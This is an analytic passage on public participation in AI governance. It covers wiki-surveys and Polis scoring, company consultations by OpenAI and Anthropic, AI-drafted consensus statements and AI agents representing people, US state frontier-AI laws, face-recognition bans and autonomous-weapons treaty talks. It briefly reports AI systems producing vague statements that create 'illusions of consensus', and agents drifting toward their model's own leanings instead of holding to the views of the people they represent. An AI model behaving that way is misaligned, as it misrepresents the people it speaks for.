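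The division between values and facts is harder to maintain when experts disagree about the facts. People cannot say whether they accept a risk without some idea of its size, and estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enormously. A panel could therefore give conditional answers. It might allow a system if the yearly risk of a disaster killing a million people is below 1 in 100,000, require further safeguards up to 1 in 10,000, and forbid it above that. Regulators would then have to say which range they believed the system was in, and why.

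Panels could also work through contradictions that a survey leaves unresolved, such as the Australians' conflicting answers about how safe AI should be. Four days of discussion would help more with this than surveying another thousand people.

### A citizens' track for the world

One country's panel has little influence on AI that companies build elsewhere. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, set out five options for involving citizens internationally in its 2024 paper *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*. They include assemblies that would review AI summits and scientific reports. The organisation is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to link local assemblies with international negotiations.

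The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's 2026 plan. International bodies would create "docking points", places in their official process where they must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The first could be the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the staff who connect them with the negotiators. The docking points would at least guarantee assemblies an official audience, which neither the Stanford poll nor the Swiss assembly had. The best-known precedent gives little support to the plan's other claim, that public participation overcomes geopolitical gridlock. A global assembly on climate presented its declaration at the Glasgow summit in 2021, but governments were free to ignore it.

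A bolder proposal is for a global assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay co-written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that two countries each gain 4 if both slow down, and that a country gains 3 if it races, whatever the other does, and nothing if it slows down alone. Each should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than three-quarters.

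Landemore and Tang argue that to become that confident, countries need a way to verify what others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government, but an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies and states might.

The comparison holds only if each government would rather slow down together than win the race. American officials who think a lead over China would bring lasting security may not share that preference, and no witness could give it to them. An assembly also cannot inspect a data centre, so it would depend on technical evaluators for the facts. A panel of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States, which is unlikely to appeal to a White House that already objects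 to global governance of AI.

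## Online consultations, company exercises and AI-assisted deliberation

Members of a citizens' panel give up whole days, so most panels have a few dozen or a few hundred people. Online tools can reach thousands of people, who each spend a few minutes, and let participants write some of the statements that others vote on. AI companies have used such tools since 2023 to consult the public about their products. Researchers have also begun to use AI to draft compromises and, later, to argue on people's behalf.

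### Choosing between two statements

In a wiki-survey, people help write the questionnaire while they answer it. Salganik and Levy (2015) describe their version, All Our Ideas, in *Wiki Surveys*. The organiser posts a question and some seed statements. Participants see two statements at a time and pick the better one, for as many rounds as they like. They can also add statements, which later participants see if the organiser approves them.

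New York City's government used a wiki-survey in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city. The survey started with 25 ideas, participants suggested 464 more, and officials accepted 244 of those. Participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The top idea was to ban fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. Officials said they would have phrased this more vaguely, as protecting the watershed. Participants in a wiki-survey can therefore call for a ban that the organisers did not list as an option.

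A statement's score is the estimated chance, out of 100, that it will beat a randomly chosen rival. Suppose there are three statements: companies should test AI models, label AI-made pictures, or halt development. Testing beats labelling in 80% of votes and halting in 70%, so it scores 75, the average of the two. Labelling beats halting in 60% of votes and scores 40, the average of 20 and 60. Halting scores 35. Voters choose between statements but never say whether they support them, so a low score means only that people preferred the other statements. People who like all three ideas could produce the same scores as people who dislike all three.

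### Finding agreement across groups

On Polis, the other main tool, people see one short statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but cannot reply to anyone. The software then places people who vote alike near each other on a map and divides the map into two to five groups.

Polis uses a formula, explained in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, to find statements that all the groups support. For each group, it adds 1 to the number of people who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first by the second. It then multiplies the groups' results together.

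Suppose there is a group of 98 people and a group of 18. In the large group 89 people agree with a first statement, and in the small group 3 do:

(90 ÷ 100) × (4 ÷ 20) = 0.18

A second statement wins over 69 people in the large group and 13 in the small one:

(70 ÷ 100) × (14 ÷ 20) = 0.49

The second statement scores much higher, although 79% of all voters agreed with the first and only 71% with the second. The small group in effect blocked the first. This scoring method comes closer to public consensus than a simple majority, but Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, so they may not match political parties or other groups people would recognise.

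The score also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. If it had found three groups, each with a result of 0.7 for the second statement, the score would have dropped to 0.34 without anyone changing their vote. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. In 42 of those, the number differed from the published one. Polis also always creates at least two groups, even when participants largely agree.

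Most participants see only part of the debate. In conversations where organisers kept admitting new statements, the typical participant voted on 15% of those available. Polis fills in the missing votes with estimates, and *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

Polis is also designed to show popular statements more often. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected, although a programming error disabled this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026. The design helps find common ground quickly, but if the first ten people to see a proposal for a halt happened to be AI enthusiasts, few others would see it.

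On Polis, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes had more people for them than against, so a majority for a particular limit on AI would not be remarkable. The Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan uses Polis statements only as a starting point for in-person negotiations, according to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024).

### What 1,000 Americans told OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran a wiki-survey with OpenAI as a "committed audience", meaning that OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans chosen to resemble the population compared statements about what is needed to make AI safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44. The table paraphrases the top and bottom five statements from the nonprofit's *Participatory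 AI Risk Prioritization* (2023).

| Rank | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and do not over-rely on it | 67 |
| 2 | There are sufficient regulations to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| 4 | People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about its functions | 63 |
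| 132–133 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| 132–133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | AI is dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI models should be as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| 136 | Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

The organisers concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The score of 20 for abolishing the rules is good evidence that people reject a "Wild West". The claim that they want regulation is vaguer, because readers can take "sufficient" regulations to mean whatever amount they favour. The organisers discussed the two lowest-scoring statements in their findings but listed the third lowest, about nuclear weapons, only in an appendix. Its low score suggests that many people who wanted rules did not want the strictest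 ones, or at least cared more about other things. Bad wording may also explain some of the low scores. "Does just repeat" is probably a typing error for "doesn't just repeat", which would reverse the meaning.

The organisers checked each participant's statement before anyone could vote on it. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant remarks and statements they could not act on. Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

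The rule had a sensible purpose. The organisers wanted to help OpenAI design tests for its models, and they could not turn a wish that nobody would build AI into a test. But OpenAI could have acted on the statement by no longer developing AI, or at least by reporting how many people wanted it to stop.

Removing an option also changes the scores of those that remain. In the example with three statements, removing the halt raises testing from 75 to 80 and lowers labelling from 40 to 20, and the results no longer show that anyone wanted a halt. The 2023 findings therefore show which ways of going ahead with AI people preferred, but they can't show a consensus for going ahead, because the organisers had removed the statement that opposed it.

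That statement would probably not have won. Later polls found that only a fifth to a third of Americans wanted a halt as their first choice, and the comparison with nuclear weapons did badly. If the statement had been left in and lost, the finding would have been more convincing, because the organisers could have said that people had a chance to reject AI altogether and preferred to regulate it.

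OpenAI sent the survey to some ChatGPT users and met six participants, who worried that relying on chatbots would weaken their ability to think for themselves. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough testing, pointed to work it had already begun and promised to support research in line with the recommendations. It did not name a product or release it would change.

### Asking how a chatbot should behave

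Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public input to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot using Polis. After moderation, 275 of the 1,127 statements remained. The researchers turned those with the broadest support across groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own for comparison.

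The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias than the model with Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a model without making it less capable. Anthropic's constitution still influenced the outcome, because the researchers stopped adding ideas when they reached 95, the number it contained, and this cutoff set how much agreement a statement needed to be included.

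In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several requests. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules.

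OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested in the answers, postponed others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It had chosen the requests and did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their answers. The public can comment on OpenAI's rules but has no vote on them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can suggest a change, and that people from several departments approve the final version.

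Stanford's forums with companies are deliberative polls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on one, supported by Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered proposals about chatbots. Each country had a control group. Participants became more positive about AI, and the views of users and non-users moved closer together.

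The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents held in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before acting.

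| Exercise | What people judged | The nearest they could come to a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | Priorities for making AI safe | Opposing all AI, which the organisers removed |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Rules for a chatbot | Forbidding some kinds of answer |
| Stanford and Meta | How chatbots should work | Opposing their use for romance |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Answers to chosen requests | Ranking an answer last |
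| Stanford's industry-wide forum, 2025 | How companies should build and use agents | Opposing agents for risky tasks |

The published accounts don't mention any vote on whether to release a product or halt development, or any promise to obey such a vote. Meta's question about romance came closest, because a "no" would have ruled out something some customers want. Companies can reasonably ask people about things they know from experience, such as whether an agent should check before it spends their money. But Stanford's lab said the industry-wide forum was "putting everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents", and the decisions it described did not include whether to build them.

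### AI that drafts a compromise

When thousands of people respond in their own words, organisers struggle to read every response, let alone find a position that most respondents could accept. Language models can do both quickly. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an early attempt, in which researchers trained a model to write statements that small groups would endorse.

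The best-known result came in 2024 from Google DeepMind's "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that the better argument should prevail over power. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One model drafts several group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the one with the most predicted support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a small margin, but the machine can serve many more groups at once.

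People can like a statement because it says very little. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines an experiment in which the makers of Polis had Anthropic's model Claude write statements likely to win agreement in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One ended "Our differences make us stronger." The most popular statements by residents were far more specific. For example, residents voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it. Connor argues that such systems create "illusions of consensus" by smoothing over the conflicts that people want settled.

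The evidence for this is limited, because nobody asked the residents to vote on Claude's statements and the model dates from 2023. But the problem could persist in better models if developers reward them for writing statements that people agree with, since an easy way to do that is to leave out whatever people disagree about. Almost everyone could accept that AI should benefit humanity, but a regulator could not use that agreement to decide whether to allow a particular system. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, warns of "the danger of engineering false consensus".

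One safeguard is to ask people whether an AI summary represents them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary for representativeness, neutrality and other qualities. Organisers who do this should also look at the ratings from each side of the argument separately, because a summary that ignores a small minority could still get a good average rating.

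### Agents that speak for people

The Habermas machine needs people to write and comment at every stage, but researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested a system that needs them only at the beginning (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). An AI agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI drafts the group's policy and revises it as the agents talk.

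The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions among simulated people about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated people already agreed. Real people disagree much more about AI, so the researchers switched to a task that forces a trade-off, dividing a budget among four safety priorities. For privacy, the four priorities were consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

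In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order. They discussed a budget themselves with four AI agents, had an agent speak for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them and 6.1 for the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, based on a questionnaire after each process. Their published effect sizes give lower figures of 58% for the direct comparison of the three processes and 40% for ratings given during the discussions. Agents did better on fairness, where they closed 82% of the gap and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

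Even the direct discussion had only one human in it, so the experiment did not compare agents with a group of people talking to one another. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked which of the two they would prefer. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that it had been "steamrolled".

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gives an agent influence. They measured this by how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose four equal shares of 25, the similarity would be 80%, because 20% of the money went elsewhere. Agents got closer to their person's budget when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also did better, and agents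 running on Claude had more influence than those running on any of the other four models.

People who know these tricks, or choose a better model, could therefore get more than their share. If everyone used the tricks, the advantages might cancel out, but the discussion would become longer and less cooperative. Four-fifths of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

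Another limit of the budget task is that someone who thought nobody should build a certain AI system could only decide how to divide the safety money. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would hold to an unpopular demand for a ban. The early agreement in the first 1,000 discussions is one reason to doubt that it would. Another is research that Anthis and colleagues cite, in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings during a debate.

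### Reach and control

The largest Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection had more than 33,000 participants, over 800 times as many as the Swiss citizens' assembly on AI. But they were supporters of a new left-wing movement in Germany, so their votes are weak evidence of what Germans in general think. Britain had the same problem in 2003 with the 37,000 questionnaires on GM crops. Polis also usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes it can vote again as a new person. Recruiting a representative sample, as most of the company exercises tried to do, reduces these problems but reaches far fewer people.

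Whoever runs a consultation can steer it by rejecting statements, without falsifying anything. Organisers of the Polis conversations rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, though a few large conversations account for many of the rejections. Many of the rejected statements were surely duplicates or nonsense, but a company that moderates a consultation about its own products has an interest in which proposals count as irrelevant or impractical.

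The companies are still worth involving because only they can change how their models behave, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published data from their exercises so that others could check them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's agents could even join discussions of confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. But people could not then check what their agents had accepted on their behalf. Cristina Lafont objected to citizens' panels because everyone else has to defer to strangers, whereas this arrangement would require people to defer to software, possibly made by the company seeking permission.

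An independent body could write the questions, moderate the statements and publish everything it removed. It could run the agents on models from several companies and always include the option of not going ahead. The company would also have to say beforehand which results would make it delay or cancel a product. This condition is the hardest to meet, because ignoring a clear "no" from the public would make the company look worse than if it had never asked.

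## How agreement becomes a rule, and why it often does not

Governments and companies can both ask people what they want and then do something else. But a government can also make a popular limit compulsory for everyone, which a company cannot, and political scientists have measured how often governments do so.

### How often majorities get their way

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 marked shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with what governments did afterwards. Policy moved the same way as opinion in 43% of cases, moved the opposite way in 22% and did not change in nearly all the rest. It moved with opinion more often when the shift was large and lasting. Leaders also persuade voters, so they may have influenced opinion in some of the cases where it matched policy.

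Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to American policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Changes that a narrow majority favoured happened about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support only about 43%. After allowing for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's opinion made almost no difference. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the others. That weakens the claim that the rich decide policy, but most changes with 80% support still did not happen.

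Public agreement often fails to become a rule partly because few voters are paying attention to the issue. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with opinion in each American state and found that policy matched the majority only about half the time, though more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that when few voters are watching, officials settle the details with the companies concerned, which know the subject best and care most about the result. American voters ranked AI low among their concerns early in 2026, so most AI bills have been quiet politics in this sense.

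Competition between parties can make up for this, but a party gains little from a popular position that its rival also claims to hold. American voters had no clear choice on AI until the autumn of 2026.

Even a popular, prominent bill can fail at any of several points. Suppose it needs the approval of a committee, two chambers, a president and a court, and has an 80% chance with each. It will survive all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The political scientist George Tsebelis calls those who can block a change "veto players", and argues that policy becomes harder to change as their number grows and their views diverge. People who want light regulation can reasonably see this as protection against laws prompted by a passing scare. But it also protects whatever policy already exists, which for frontier AI has mostly meant no rules.

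### What people in seven countries chose

We can't tell whether a law departs from public opinion unless we know what kind of law people want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about this. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of randomly combined features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters.

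Each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, with three pairs each on AI at work, in policing and in war. A proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while government authorship and international scope added only about 3 points each. These effects are roughly additive, so people would choose an international safety rule made by governments about 59% of the time, and a national rule written by firms to promote innovation about 41% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg say the most popular combination resembles the EU's AI Act and the least popular resembles the current American approach.

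| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Not clear | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | Not clear | International |
| South Africa | Safety | Not clear | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
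| United States | Safety | Governments | Not clear |

Many of these preferences were probably mild. Participants chose whichever proposal appeared first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as its purpose. Because the order was random, this doesn't bias the comparison. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention test. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, which suggests that inattention hid some of the effect.

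Although respondents' choices favored some features over others, even proposals with the less popular features were rated above the midpoint on average, so a legislature could pass almost any of these rules and truthfully claim public support. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that over 90% of Americans consider "guardrails" for AI important, which leaves lawmakers just as much choice over which rules to pass. None of the proposals in the experiment was a ban, and none mentioned what safety would cost.

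Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. Most legislators come from that group, which may be one reason why laws give safety less weight than the public does. However, the comparison was exploratory and did not focus on legislators specifically.

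### The American state laws

California's legislature first tried to forbid dangerous releases with SB 1047, a bill it passed in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to have an outside auditor and a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost but ignored whether they were used for something risky. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more disclosure, partly to give the state evidence for later rules.

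The result was SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Like the companies' own frameworks, it sets no probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop.

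New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

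Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and come closest to the independent safety standards that most Americans want. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but a company with lax rules can still pass.

Legislators had practical reasons to settle for disclosure. A prohibition on "unreasonable" risk requires somebody to decide how much risk is reasonable, and no state had a staff that could judge a frontier model. Many large developers had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, so a law requiring them to do so added little burden and gave them less to oppose. Most voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban, but they wanted more than transparency. In California and New York, both legislatures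 voted for a prohibition, and the shift to disclosure came after the bills reached the governors.

In Washington, opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

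Congress could override these state laws. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the suspension covered laws on AI development, which would probably include SB 53. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced an audit every six months, twice as often as in Illinois.

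On audits alone, this was stricter than any state law. But a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI, and unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state protections. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, even though Trahan had helped write it. The many points at which a bill can fail have kept Congress from passing the national standards that most voters want and from overriding the state laws.

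### Face recognition in American cities

Cities passed outright bans on face recognition, though the national public had not clearly asked for them. In a Pew survey published in 2022, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure.

San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, when its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use face recognition. Civil-liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, warning of constant surveillance and of software that made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. The police had tested face recognition but were not using it, so they gave up little. More than a dozen other cities followed. Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence. On the same day, newspapers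 reported that Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match.

Few people can block a measure in a city council, and in these cities one side was much better organised than the other. The same conditions made some of the bans easy to reverse. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a steep rise in killings, the council let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using the technology without its express permission in 2021. A year later it allowed them to use software that had scored at least 98% in a federal accuracy test. Once voters were worried about crime, the bans had a visible drawback, and they had never had firm public support nationally.

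Where bans survived, police sometimes found ways around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run face-recognition searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts for two years from a private network of face-recognition cameras, although the city's loosened rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. A ban on a police department's use of AI is much harder to enforce when someone outside the department can supply the results.

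The city bans were stricter than national opinion when councils adopted them, and later changes brought some of them closer to it. Supporters can answer that people who are wrongly arrested are a minority, and that a majority vote is a poor way to decide whether to protect a minority. This is a fair argument for the bans, but it does not rest on public consensus.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

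Opinion is more one-sided on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), by the polling company Ipsos, reports that 56% of people surveyed opposed their use in 2017 and 61% in 2018. Two years later, a 28-country survey again found about 61% opposed. Two-thirds of those opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Campaigners for a ban commissioned these polls, and in ten of the 28 countries the samples were richer and better connected than the general population.

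For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. They did so independently of any campaign. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, while people were fairly open to the other uses. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they thought their country would need it.

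Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

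By the autumn of 2026, countries were arguing over the timetable for a treaty on AI weapons. Seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed 25 days of negotiation and a finished draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower plan of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028. At the UN, 163 countries had just backed a resolution on these weapons, which needed only a majority to pass but binds nobody (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

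The decisive conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). They will draft rules over the next two years, which may be binding or optional. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

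By then, many governments had moved closer to their voters' views. In 2019 a YouGov poll in ten European countries found that roughly 73% wanted their government to work for an international ban. Human Rights Watch's *europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) criticised all ten governments for not doing so. Two of them, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven that proposed negotiations in 2026. The gap between public opinion and the outcome therefore arose mainly at the last step, where the consensus rule let a few military powers block all the other states. But not all of the holdouts were acting against public opinion at home. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, support for the weapons was highest in India, at 50%, and Israel, at 41%.

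### Rules that nobody can check

A government that wants to ban autonomous weapons still has to know whether its rivals are complying. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check a military's account of an attack. Each time an operator ordered an attack, the weapon would store a sealed record of the order and of what the operator saw. The military would give an international body only a short code computed from the record. The code would reveal nothing secret, but it would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the full record and check it against the code. This could expose a false account of a particular strike, but it would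 not reveal autonomous weapons that an army was stockpiling for a war.

Frontier AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training it takes so many chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips in large data centres should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips fit the training runs the developer had declared. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run. If every chip in that run holds some trace of it, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

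The calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about. Governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards, which smuggling already makes difficult. More efficient training methods would also let a developer do more with fewer hidden chips. Such a system could probably expose a very large project, which matters most for a limit on superintelligence, but it would do little to stop a small laboratory from adapting a model that anyone can download.

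### Rivals who have not agreed

Verification is of little use if a rival refuses to sign a treaty. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents preferred national rules on AI in warfare and Americans had no clear preference, while people in most of the other countries wanted international rules. The two governments that matter most to a treaty therefore face the least public pressure to negotiate one.

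Willing countries can go ahead without the holdouts. Talks on landmines under the same convention failed to produce a ban in 1996, so Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a treaty the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty helped to make landmines disreputable, and production and trade fell sharply. The weakness of such a treaty is that members may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined, and thought they might need landmines.

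A coalition without the United States and China would achieve even less on frontier AI, since those two countries have nearly all the leading developers. It could still keep dangerous systems out of its markets, as the EU does with the practices in Article 5 of its AI Act. That gives foreign companies a reason to change what they sell there, but not what they build at home.

A country can also adopt a limit that takes effect only when its rivals adopt it too. The United States, for example, could pass a limit on AI that improves AI, but suspend it until China had an equivalent law and inspectors had confirmed that China was enforcing it. Congress could then vote for a limit without slowing American companies alone, which would address much of the argument about losing the race. But the condition may never be met. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot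 take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine still have not. Almost every country has stopped testing anyway, partly because a worldwide network of sensors would probably detect an explosion, but no comparable network exists for AI training runs.
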